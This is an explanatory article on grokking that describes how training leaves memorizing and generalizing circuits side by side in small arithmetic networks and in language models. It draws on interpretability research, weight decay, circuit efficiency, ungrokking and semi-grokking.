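# How training leaves memorizing and generalizing circuits side by side in one network

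## What does it mean for one network to hold both circuits?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples with known answers, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. More than one setting of the weights will usually fit the examples. The weights can store the answers one by one, like a printed multiplication table, or they can carry out a rule that produces the answers. Training sometimes leaves both mechanisms in one network. Researchers have studied this most closely in very small networks that do arithmetic. Something similar may occur in large language models, which appear to reach the answers to some questions in more than one way.

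### Fitting the examples and finding the rule

Researchers tell a stored table from a rule by testing the network on examples held out of training. A network that has only stored answers gets the training examples right but does no better than chance on the held-out examples, at least when nothing about an unseen example reveals its answer.

The raw output of such a network is a list of scores, one for each possible answer. These scores are the logits. A standard formula turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

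P(answer *i*) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding 1 to all of them leaves every probability where it was.

Many training runs also use weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks all the weights toward zero. A weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it back up, so a mechanism that does little to lower the error tends to fade.

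In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the behavior that made this subject popular. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to fill in tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol that carried no information about its size or order. When they trained on half of the division table, accuracy on that half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to reach the same level.

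They called this late rise grokking. It happened in that run without weight decay, although weight decay did the most, of all the changes they tried, to help networks generalize from less data. Grokking doesn't always happen: on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks fitted their training examples but never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

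Accuracy curves alone can't establish that a rule has replaced a stored table, because they measure only the network's outputs. To describe what is inside the network, researchers use the notion of a circuit.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In every layer, attention heads move information between tokens, neurons transform the information at each token, and both add their results to the vectors. A circuit is a set of components, such as weights, neurons and attention heads, that together carry out one identifiable computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set of components that does the job, only a sufficient one. Two circuits may therefore overlap, and where one ends is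 partly the researcher's decision.

A memorizing circuit outputs stored answers that work only for particular training examples, while a generalizing circuit computes answers using a rule that also works for unseen examples.

### A question with two routes

The same issue arises in language models, with facts in place of numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". This is a two-hop question because it chains two atomic facts (single stored relations): Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the two facts.

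In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) use function notation to distinguish the two mechanisms. If f maps a city to its state and g maps a state to its capital, then the answer for a city x is g(f(x)). When x is a city in Texas, a network using the compositional route first computes f(x), which is Texas, and then applies g to it. On the direct route, the network computes the answer from x without computing Texas as an intermediate step.

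A model can learn a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" if the two words often turn up in the same passages of training text. It can also guess an answer that is common for questions of that form. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, introduces a test set built to exclude both possibilities.

The direct route need not be memorization, though. Khandelwal and Pavlick studied a range of two-step tasks in Llama 3 (3B), an open language model. They measured how well a single shift, fixed within each task, carried the vector for the input to the vector for the final answer. The better the shift fitted, the weaker the trace of the intermediate answer (r² = 0.65 across tasks). For example, they found no readable trace of the director when the model went from a film to its director's birth year. A film's vector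 might already encode its decade, which narrows down the birth year considerably. The model could use that regularity for films whose pairing with a birth year never appeared in training, so the direct route would still generalize.

The compositional route also relies heavily on memory. No rule derives Austin from Texas, so a network has to store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas whichever route it uses. Chaining is the part that generalizes, because it lets a network answer questions that combine atomic facts never paired in training. If a network has instead stored "the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin" as one item, it can't use that item to answer the same question about El Paso. The answer is still Austin, but the network would need a separate entry for it.

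The two distinctions match neatly only in artificial settings. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on invented facts that linked entities at random. The random links had no pattern for a direct route to use, so any direct route had to be memorized. In a model trained on ordinary text, researchers have to show case by case that a direct route is memorized.

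### Tools for looking inside

The logit lens exploits the fact that a transformer builds its output by repeated addition. If h is a token's vector after some layer, the final logits come from h plus everything the later layers add, first normalized and then multiplied by an output matrix W. The logit lens leaves out the later additions and computes

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

which gives the word that would score highest if the network stopped there. A high rank for Texas halfway through the Dallas question hints at a compositional route. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method fails to give plausible readings on several families of models, and that it systematically overrates some words even where it seems to work.

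The logit lens can also miss things. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) found that in Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, the logit lens could read the state at the city's token only from about layer 22 of 34. A second lens, which corrects for what later layers typically do to a vector, could read it from about layer 7. Failing to see Texas with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that Texas isn't represented there.

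A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the network's internal vectors, for instance to predict the state from the vector at the city's token. If the probe succeeds on cities outside its training set, the vectors contain information about the state in an easily extracted form, but the network may not use that information. For example, a probe could find Texas in the vector for Dallas because that vector contains a lot of geographic information, even if the network produces Austin entirely by the direct route.

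Ablation is cruder, but it directly tests whether the network uses a component. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the network's answer gets worse. If it does, the network depended on something in that component, though the experiment doesn't show what, and the replacement values may put the network in a state that no real input would produce. If it doesn't, the component may have been irrelevant, or another may have taken over its role. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads that become active only when an ablation disables the usual ones.

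Activation patching replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from another run. If a model answers "Austin" to a question about Dallas, one would run the same question about Oakland, save the vector at the city's token, insert it into the Dallas run, and see whether the answer changes to "Sacramento." Because the two questions differ only in the city, the experiment isolates whatever depends on the city.

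The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Spoiling a run that works tests whether a state is *necessary* for the answer, and repairing a run that fails tests whether it is *sufficient*. Suppose either route alone is enough to produce Austin. Spoiling one route at a time then changes nothing, so the test of necessity identifies neither route, while the test of sufficiency identifies both. Anyone looking for two circuits in one network is looking for this kind of redundancy, so the choice of test matters.

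A patch or a narrower edit can also correct a conclusion based on what can be read from the network. In the Dallas-type questions, Zahedi and colleagues could read the state at both the city's token and the last token. Replacing it with another state produced the new state's capital in 92% of pairs at the city's token, but in at most 8% at the last token.

### Three meanings of coexistence

"The network contains both circuits" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

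The two circuits may handle different inputs. An experiment by Power and colleagues comes close to showing this. They gave some of the training equations wrong answers, drawn at random from other equations. Every network eventually fitted all its training examples, including the wrong ones, and up to about 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to accuracy on the test examples. No sensible rule yields the wrong answers, so the network must have stored them, but it needs a rule to solve equations it hasn't seen. To confirm this division with ablations, one would want to show that removing one set of components makes the network lose the wrong answers but keep the rest, and that removing another set does the opposite.

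Even that would not show whether the rule also runs on the exceptions and is outweighed there. The claim that both circuits run on the same input while one determines the answer needs separate evidence. For Power's networks, it could come from the logit of the *correct* answer on a wrongly labeled equation. If that logit is well above those of the other answers that don't match the label, the rule is active there and the stored answer outweighs it. On a two-hop question, the evidence would be a trace of each route in the undisturbed run, together with edits showing that changing one route alters the answer and changing the other doesn't. The traces must come from the undisturbed run because an ablation can activate a backup circuit that was idle before, and that circuit may then produce the answer.

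Finally, both circuits may add to the logit of the same answer. This can happen easily in a transformer, because its logits are close to a sum of contributions from separate components. In an invented example, the direct route adds 3 to the logit of Austin and the compositional route adds 4, while the only rival answer, Houston, has a logit of 2.

| Routes left in place | Logit of Austin | Logit of Houston | Probability of Austin |
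|---|---|---|---|
| both | 7 | 2 | 99% |
| compositional only | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| direct only | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| neither | 0 | 2 | 12% |

Austin is the top answer in each of the first three rows, so a researcher who recorded only whether the answer was right would see no effect from removing either route and might conclude that neither does anything. The logits show both contributions, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to accuracy as a measure. Evidence that the network holds both circuits would be a partial drop in the logit difference when either route is removed and a much larger drop when both are.

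Real networks don't match the table this neatly. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components restored about 70% of the logit lost to an ablation, so the measured drop was only about 30% of the original component's contribution. Ablation will therefore tend to understate how much each of two overlapping circuits contributes.

Lindsey and colleagues report that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" a shortcut on a single input, the Dallas question, so the model doesn't simply use one circuit for some questions and the other for the rest. When the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This shows that the two-step reasoning can determine the answer, but not how much the shortcut had contributed to the original one.

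In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that in small transformers trained on modular addition, weight decay removes the memorizing components late in grokking, after the generalizing circuit has formed. One hypothesis is that language models keep both circuits active for rare combinations of facts because these combinations get too little training for the compositional route to displace the direct one. Much of the evidence bearing on this hypothesis comes from networks far smaller than any commercial language model.

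## Why are both circuits present before the network generalizes?

The best understood of these small networks adds two numbers modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues worked out its rule in enough detail to remove the rule's contribution to the output at any point in training and measure what remained. They found that the rule developed over thousands of epochs (passes through the training examples) while the network got no better at unseen sums.

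### Addition by rotation

The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. As in Power's experiments, it receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols. The researchers trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got every training sum right, but it needed around 10,000 epochs to do nearly as well on the rest.

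Its rule works like a dial with 113 marks. To add 100 and 20, turn the pointer 100 marks and then 20 more. It passes the top once and stops at 7, which is 120 modulo 113, so wrapping round takes no extra step. The network records positions on the dial as cosines and sines, and it can gear the dial so that each unit moves the pointer *k* marks instead of one. With w = 2πk/113, the computation runs as follows:

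1. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these together to get cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) and add the result to the logit of *c*.

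The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct answer, but some wrong answers come very close. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the cosines for several frequencies therefore leaves one clear peak, at the correct answer. This network used five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

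To check this account, the researchers measured the loss, the error that training reduces, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability results in a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. When the researchers removed the directions in the neurons' output that carry the five frequencies, the finished network's loss rose from nearly zero to 5.27, worse than guessing. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with that sum lowered the loss slightly.

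### Restricted and excluded loss

Once the researchers knew the frequencies, they could go back to copies of the network saved earlier in training. For each copy, they used a Fourier transform, which loses no information, to rewrite the logits on all 12,769 sums as a combination of waves in *a* and *b*.

The *restricted loss* is the loss measured after deleting everything except a constant term and the 20 wave terms that make up the algorithm's output at the five frequencies. This isolates the generalizing circuit because stored answers follow no periodic pattern. They should be spread thinly over thousands of waves, so the deletion removes almost all of them.

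They computed the *excluded loss* by deleting only the five frequencies, which removes the algorithm's entire contribution but very little of the stored answers. They measured this loss only on the training sums, because stored answers don't help on any others.

Both measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so nobody could have computed them during training. They also divide up the network's output, and even if the output splits cleanly in two, the same neurons may contribute to both memorizing and generalizing.

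Over the main training run the curves moved like this:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

In the first 1,400 epochs, deleting the five frequencies does little harm to performance on the training sums, so the network must be fitting them some other way. For the next 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses stay flat while the excluded loss rises, so the answers to the training sums depend more and more on the algorithm. During this phase the circuits coexist in the strongest sense distinguished earlier, because both run on the same training sum and both add to the logit of its correct answer.

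The sum of the squared weights falls throughout circuit formation and then drops sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which favors the generalizing algorithm over memorization because the algorithm fits the training data with smaller weights.

In four more runs from other random starting points, each network learned the same kind of algorithm with its own three or four frequencies. Memorization was over by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the later phases came at different times.

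### Why accuracy jumps only in cleanup

The network still fails on unseen sums at epoch 9,000, even though the algorithm is already there, because the memorizing circuit's weights produce logits for every input, including those they were never fitted to. In the discussion under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the project, Nanda guesses that memorization is more like a badly shaped curve forced through all the training points than a list of separate items. Such a curve can take any value between those points.

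As an invented example, suppose the two circuits always add a total of 12 to the logits. On a training sum, both add their share to the correct answer's logit. On an unseen sum, the generalizing circuit adds its share to the correct answer's logit, and the memorizing circuit adds its share to one wrong answer's logit. All other logits are 0. The last four columns give the probability of the correct answer.

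| Algorithm's share | Memorizing circuit's share | Training sum | Training sum, algorithm deleted | Unseen sum | Unseen sum, memorizing circuit deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | >99% | >99% | <1% | 1% |
| 4 | 8 | >99% | 96% | 2% | 33% |
| 5 | 7 | >99% | 91% | 11% | 57% |
| 7 | 5 | >99% | 57% | 81% | 91% |
| 12 | 0 | >99% | 1% | >99% | >99% |

The shares change steadily, while the training column stays constant. On the unseen sum, the correct answer overtakes the wrong one when the algorithm's share passes 6, and its probability goes from 11% to 81% as that share rises by two units. If most unseen sums pass that point at about the same time, test accuracy jumps even though nothing inside the network has changed abruptly. In the second row, the algorithm alone would already pick the correct answer, with a logit of 4 against 0 for everything else, but the memorizing circuit gives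 a wrong answer a higher logit.

The real network behaved much like this. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies, accuracy rose well before the intact network's test accuracy did. But the exchange was less even than in the table, because the excluded loss had stopped rising by the time the test loss fell.

### Permutations and hidden products

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found the same sequence in a different kind of problem, so the evidence extends beyond one network doing one task. They trained a network with one hidden layer to combine permutations of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible reorderings, the network had to output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying one and then the other, where the order matters, unlike in addition.

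The network's algorithm generalizes the dial. It represents each reordering by a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with each candidate answer. Several families of matrices work, and they have the same role as frequencies in addition. In the main run the network used two of them. Near epoch 250 it learned the "sign" family, which records only whether a reordering is even or odd. Near epoch 50,000 it learned a family of 4 × 4 matrices, which is enough to identify the answer.

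Restricted and excluded loss again divided the run into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup, but Chughtai and colleagues call the phases "partially overlapping." The sign family is a working part of the general rule and appeared almost at once, so describing the phases as strictly ordered would be misleading. Its early arrival did little for test accuracy because knowing that an answer is even still leaves 60 candidates.

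Their results also show that the two measures don't always separate the circuits cleanly. For transformers trained on addition modulo 118, the average test loss was about 0.0000002, while the restricted loss was 0.26. The network evidently used something beyond the frequencies that the researchers kept.

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) examined neurons instead of frequencies. The network received 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and had to output the product of three of them without being told which three. It had 1,000 hidden neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples. At each stage of training, the researchers removed as many neurons as they could without changing any prediction, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, and counted the neurons that remained.

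Before the network generalized, its predictions depended on a large part of the hidden layer. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three of the runs and eight in the other two. Giving each pattern of three signs its own neuron takes eight neurons, and the researchers also found a construction that uses six, so they suspect the network was doing something similar. Until shortly before the transition, the weights of these neurons were about the same size as those of the others. Then they grew rapidly while the rest shrank.

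This looks more abrupt than circuit formation in modular addition, which took 8,000 epochs, but the size of a neuron's weights is a cruder measure than restricted loss. It doesn't show whether small weights already point in a useful direction.

"Dense" and "sparse" also don't correspond exactly to "memorizing" and "generalizing." Merrill and colleagues describe the dense network as "not exactly memorizing." In a separate experiment on arithmetic tables, their networks scored above chance on unseen additions before grokking, but near zero on unseen divisions. The addition score matched the share of test sums that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result. A network that has stored 3 + 5 can answer 5 + 3 if it ignores order, but this doesn't work for division. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) counts such lookups as a second kind of memorization,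 which seems reasonable, though it means a memorizing circuit can get a few unseen examples right.

Sparsity also depends on the training procedure. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that different learning rules spread the same periodic computation for modular addition over anything from a small group of neurons to nearly the whole network. Grokking isn't guaranteed on the hidden-product task either. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found no grokking in its runs on that task, where the memorizing solution had smaller weights than the final one. All 20 of its runs on modular multiplication grokked.

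### In sequence or in parallel?

Each phase is named for the circuit that is changing the curves at the time, but that circuit may have started growing long before. The names can therefore misleadingly suggest that the network builds one circuit and then the other.

In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a public dialogue, interpretability researchers Kaarel and Dmitry set out two possibilities. Both circuits may grow from the start of training at different speeds, or the weights may drift until they happen to form a tiny working version of the generalizing algorithm, which training then enlarges.

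The different-speeds account has a plausible mechanism. Early in training, the network can lower the loss by raising the correct logit for each example separately, which takes no coordination. The generalizing algorithm's parts are useful only in combination. A circular embedding achieves little until some neurons multiply its cosines, and those neurons achieve little until the output weights read them correctly. Each part therefore gets only a weak gradient at first, which strengthens as the others improve. The gradient persists even after the network gets all the training sums right, because the loss never reaches exactly zero and a higher correct logit always lowers it a little.

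*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* tested a simplified version of this idea in a simulation with one logit for each circuit. A fast memorizing circuit and a slower generalizing one that needs less weight were enough to reproduce the shape of the grokking curves. This shows that different learning speeds could produce grokking, though other mechanisms might produce the same curves. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tests the idea more strictly by measuring the two learning times and checking whether they predict the model size at which grokking begins.

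In modular addition, the restricted loss falls for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumps, and the strength of each of the five cosines in the logits grows smoothly. These measurements rule out the possibility that the network finds the generalizing circuit by chance just before the jump.

Measurements of restricted loss reveal much less about the first thousand epochs. Suppose the algorithm's correct logit starts at 0.01 and doubles every 500 epochs. It would reach about 10 after 5,000 epochs, but at the start it would lower the restricted loss by only 0.01 from a blind guess of 4.73. On a graph, this would look the same as having no circuit. In the discussion under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda concedes that it is hard to tell a circuit present in the random starting weights from one found in the first 200 steps. His favorite evidence that the circuit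 is there from the start is that the initial embedding already looks roughly circular when viewed along the axes that matter at the end. Kaarel and Dmitry show a plot from their own experiments in which the frequencies that eventually dominate begin to separate from the others very early.

More recent theory also points to the starting weights. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified two-layer network that all the frequencies compete inside each neuron from the beginning. The frequency that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights wins, growing exponentially faster than the others. In most of their experiments, they trained on the complete addition table, so there were no unseen sums and no grokking to explain. When they held some sums back, they concluded that the network memorized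 through a disturbed version of the same competition, and that weight decay later pruned the result into clean frequencies. If that is right, the stored answers and the algorithm develop from the same early features, and there may be no clear answer to which came first.

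## What decides whether the memorizing circuit is removed?

Once a network gets every training sum right, its accuracy on those sums no longer favors either circuit. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues argue that weight decay then favors the circuit that can produce the same logits with smaller weights. Their theory also implies that this should be the memorizing circuit when there are too few training examples. From this they predicted two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported.

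### The price of a logit

Training with weight decay lowers the sum of two quantities:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

The number α sets the strength of weight decay. Even after the network fits every training example, larger logits still lower the prediction loss, but they usually need larger weights, which raise the weight decay penalty. The weights settle where further growth would raise the penalty as much as it lowers the prediction loss.

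When two circuits both raise the correct logit, the prediction loss on the training examples depends only on their combined contribution to that logit. Training can therefore weaken one circuit and strengthen the other without making any training answer worse. This lowers the total loss if the second circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces a larger logit for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

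In one modular addition run, picked at random by Varma and colleagues, the network had perfect training accuracy by step 200, but the generalizing circuit didn't start to replace the memorizing one until about step 1,500. Before then, both circuits' contributions to the correct logit rose while the weights shrank, possibly because training was removing weights that neither circuit needed. By step 4,000 the memorizing circuit's contribution was close to zero, and by step 6,000 the network generalized well.

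### Why memorizing gets more expensive with more data

A table of stored answers needs a new entry for each sum added to the training set, while the rule for addition doesn't need to change.

The full argument involves two networks, one trained on a set of examples and the other on the same set plus one more. On average, the second can't be more efficient, because it would then have been the better solution for the smaller set too. If the first network already answers the new example correctly, nothing has to change. If it doesn't, the second network needs extra weight to correct the answer. A memorizing circuit therefore loses efficiency with nearly every added example, while a generalizing circuit keeps its efficiency.

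Storing the answers to a handful of examples presumably takes less squared weight than building an algorithm out of cosines. If memorizing starts out needing less but needs more with each added example, the two amounts must be equal at some dataset size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. In an invented example, the algorithm needs 1,000 units of squared weight to produce a certain logit, and each stored answer needs one unit. The critical size is then 1,000 examples. Weight decay favors the memorizing circuit below that size and the algorithm above it.

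Changing the strength of weight decay scales the penalties on both circuits equally, so it shouldn't change the critical dataset size, though it may change how long the generalizing circuit takes to replace the memorizing one. A critical size may not exist for every task, because if there are few possible inputs, even memorizing all of them may incur only a small penalty.

### Measuring the costs

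Varma and colleagues tested the theory on the same modular addition task as Nanda and colleagues. To measure how large each circuit's weights had to be, they needed networks with only one of the two circuits. For the memorizing circuit, they gave the training sums random answers, so there was no rule to learn. For the generalizing circuit, they trained on large parts of the addition table and checked that the cosine algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They repeated this with different dataset sizes, strengths of weight decay and random starting weights.

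The weight norm rose with the number of examples among memorizing networks with similar logits, but stayed the same among generalizing networks. However, the measurements varied a lot with the starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones. In the online discussion of *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, one of the researchers cautions that storing random answers may differ from what the memorizing circuit does in an ordinary run.

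To test the critical size more directly, the researchers next trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they had learned the rule, and then continued training on a small subset. Nothing in the subset contradicted the rule. But if the subset was smaller than the critical size, storing its answers would take smaller weights than computing them with the rule, so weight decay should bring memorization back.

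Varma and colleagues had predicted this reversal, which they call ungrokking. Accuracy on the omitted sums fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero when the subset was below a fairly narrow range of sizes, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. Changing the strength of weight decay barely changed these results. Many networks also lost the ability to generalize on nine other tasks, which combined numbers or permutations. On most of those tasks, the transition came at the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay.

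Networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, but here the network trained only on part of the old material. Varma argued in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2024) that losing the rule this way counts against some other explanations of grokking. If a network groks only because it finds a good representation of the numbers, or finds the rule by chance, it shouldn't lose the rule when examples are removed. He also conceded that the theory predicts a threshold but not where it lies.

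### Training near the critical size

At the critical size, where the two circuits are equally efficient, the theory allowed training either to settle on one circuit or to leave a mixture with middling accuracy on unseen sums. To find out which would happen, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly more than their estimate of the critical size. They expected random variation to leave a few of these networks with two almost equally efficient circuits.

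At least six of the 200 runs ended with partial generalization, called semi-grokking. One of these networks reached 83% accuracy on unseen sums. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully. In a run with 1,532 sums, accuracy rose to about 55% at epoch 8 million and stayed there for 10 million epochs. Then the weight norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%.

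The researchers suspect training had found a more efficient version of the rule at that point, perhaps one with better frequencies. They guess that many of the runs still at a middling level would eventually have done the same. Semi-grokking therefore shows that partial generalization can last for millions of epochs after a network fits its training examples, but not that it would last forever.

A mixture also wasn't necessarily the best solution available in those runs. One network that started from random weights got about 70% of unseen sums right after training on roughly 2,000 sums. Networks that had first learned the rule on the full table kept about the same accuracy when then trained on only 800 to 1,000. On small subsets, the networks that began with the rule always reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so the latter had evidently missed a better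 solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because it depends on which circuits training happens to find.

Middling accuracy alone doesn't show that both circuits contribute to the same answers, so the researchers split the correct logit into a part that the cosine algorithm could produce and a remainder, which they attributed to memorization. In the ungrokking runs, the ratio of the first part to the second rose smoothly with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. This suggests that both circuits add to the logit of the same answer, in proportions that depend on the amount of data.

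This division is only approximate, because both circuits favor the correct answer on a training sum, so the cosine part can include some of the memorizing circuit's contribution. In semi-grokking runs, the remainder was sometimes strongly negative.

Varma expects semi-grokking to be very rare in realistic settings. He explained on AXRP that it requires two clearly different families of circuits with almost equal efficiency, with no circuits in between that do the task well, and that training has to find both families. A realistic task usually allows many partial solutions.

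### When is a mixture cheapest?

A memorizing circuit can keep supplying part of the logit even when it is clearly less efficient. Whether it does depends on how quickly a circuit's weight-decay penalty rises with the logit it supplies.

Suppose the generalizing circuit supplies a logit of g and the memorizing circuit supplies a logit of m, with g + m = 10. The total penalty is gᵃ + 4mᵃ, so the memorizing circuit incurs four times the penalty of the generalizing circuit for a logit of the same size. The exponent *a* determines how the penalty grows with the size of the logit.

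| g | m | Cost if a = 2 | Cost if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2 | **80** | 8.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 11.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 400 | 12.6 |

With a = 2, the penalty is lowest at g = 8 and m = 2. Each further unit of logit adds more penalty than the one before, so when the rule already supplies nearly all of the logit, a little memorization adds less penalty than a little more of the rule. The minimum is where a small increase in either circuit would add the same penalty, which means 2g = 8m.

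With a = 0.5, the combination with the lowest penalty is g = 10 and m = 0. Each circuit's first unit of logit now adds the most to the penalty, so splitting the logit between two circuits adds that amount twice.

In this second case, a network that starts with m = 10 would have a much lower cost if it switched completely to the rule. But a small step in that direction raises the cost, which climbs to about 13.0 at g = 0.6 before it starts to fall. A process that takes only small, cost-reducing steps would therefore keep memorizing. Varma and colleagues raise a similar possibility for the critical size, where the memorizing circuit might always dominate because the network learns it first.

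They derive the same division more generally by supposing that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its logits by c^κ, as in a simple network with κ layers. Weight decay depends on the square of the weights, so the exponent in the illustration is a = 2/κ. The two cases above correspond to κ = 1 and κ = 4. In both, the memorizing circuit needs twice the weight norm of the generalizing one to produce the same logit.

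They proved that if κ is below 2, every circuit keeps a share proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2−κ))

where P is the weight norm that the circuit needs for a logit of standard size. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit takes everything. Their simulation of grokking used κ = 1.2 and norms of 1 and 2. At its optimum, the generalizing circuit's logit is eight times the memorizing circuit's, so even this idealized network never removes memorization completely. Such a remnant wouldn't show up in test accuracy, since the rule easily outweighs it on unseen sums.

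It is hard to tell which case applies to a real network. The transformers that learned modular addition have an embedding, two sets of neuron weights and a set of output weights. If each counts as a layer, κ is at least 4, and the more efficient circuit should completely replace the other. But the logit ratio changes smoothly, which looks more like a mixture of the two.

Real circuits may not follow a power law. One of the researchers writes in the online discussion that the team had expected one and that nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict it, although they may have measured the wrong thing. The proof also treats the circuits as separate parts that interact only when their logits are added, an assumption Varma called "completely unrealistic" on AXRP. He said that training in a real network can also strengthen a circuit by duplicating it instead of enlarging its weights. The theorem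 explains why both circuits can persist, but it can't be used to predict which networks will keep both.

### Weak weight decay and short training

Without weight decay, the pressure to remove the memorizing circuit is much weaker. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of p, a small increase in that answer's logit lowers the prediction loss by 1 − p times the increase, which is one ten-thousandth of the increase at p = 99.99%. The memorizing circuit still helps on the training sums, so the remaining gradient tends to strengthen it slightly.

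Weak weight decay can remove the memorizing circuit, but slowly. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) studied an idealized form of training that takes infinitely small steps. They proved that when weight decay is very weak, training first fits the examples as if there were no weight decay. It begins to drift toward solutions with smaller weights only after a time of order 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. Halving the weight decay therefore roughly doubles the wait, and stopping before then leaves a network that fits its examples but has barely started to shrink its weights.

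*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this drift with a model that has only three weights and one training example. The model multiplies each of three input numbers by a separate weight and adds the results, and it is trained to output 3 when the inputs are 1, 1 and 1. Weights of 3, 0 and 0 fit the example perfectly, but they make the model triple the first number and ignore the other two. During training, the model first reaches weights that add up to 3, then slowly moves to the set with the smallest norm, which is 1, 1 and 1. Those weights add any three numbers correctly.

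Power and colleagues saw networks grok without weight decay, so it can't be the only force that favors the generalizing circuit. Varma and colleagues call this earlier result the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent itself also prefers efficient circuits, though more weakly, and that this adds to the effect of weight decay.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a reason why grokking often fails without weight decay. After a network has fitted its training examples, most of each update just enlarges the weights it already has. This raises all the logits in proportion and lowers the loss without changing any answers. Eventually the correct logit is so far ahead, by about 16 in 32-bit arithmetic, that the computer rounds the other answers' contributions to zero. The computed loss is then exactly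 zero, the gradient on the correct answer's logit vanishes, and the network stops learning the rule.

The researchers trained networks on modular addition without weight decay. With enough training data, the networks began to generalize, then stopped when rounding errors set in, which happened later with more precise arithmetic. With 40% of the addition table as training data, a network that used the standard formula for probabilities never began to generalize. When the researchers replaced the exponential in that formula with a slower-growing function, the network grokked, even though its weight norm rose substantially.

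In another experiment, a transformer was trained on modular subtraction without the part of each update that only enlarges or shrinks the existing weights. It reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting.

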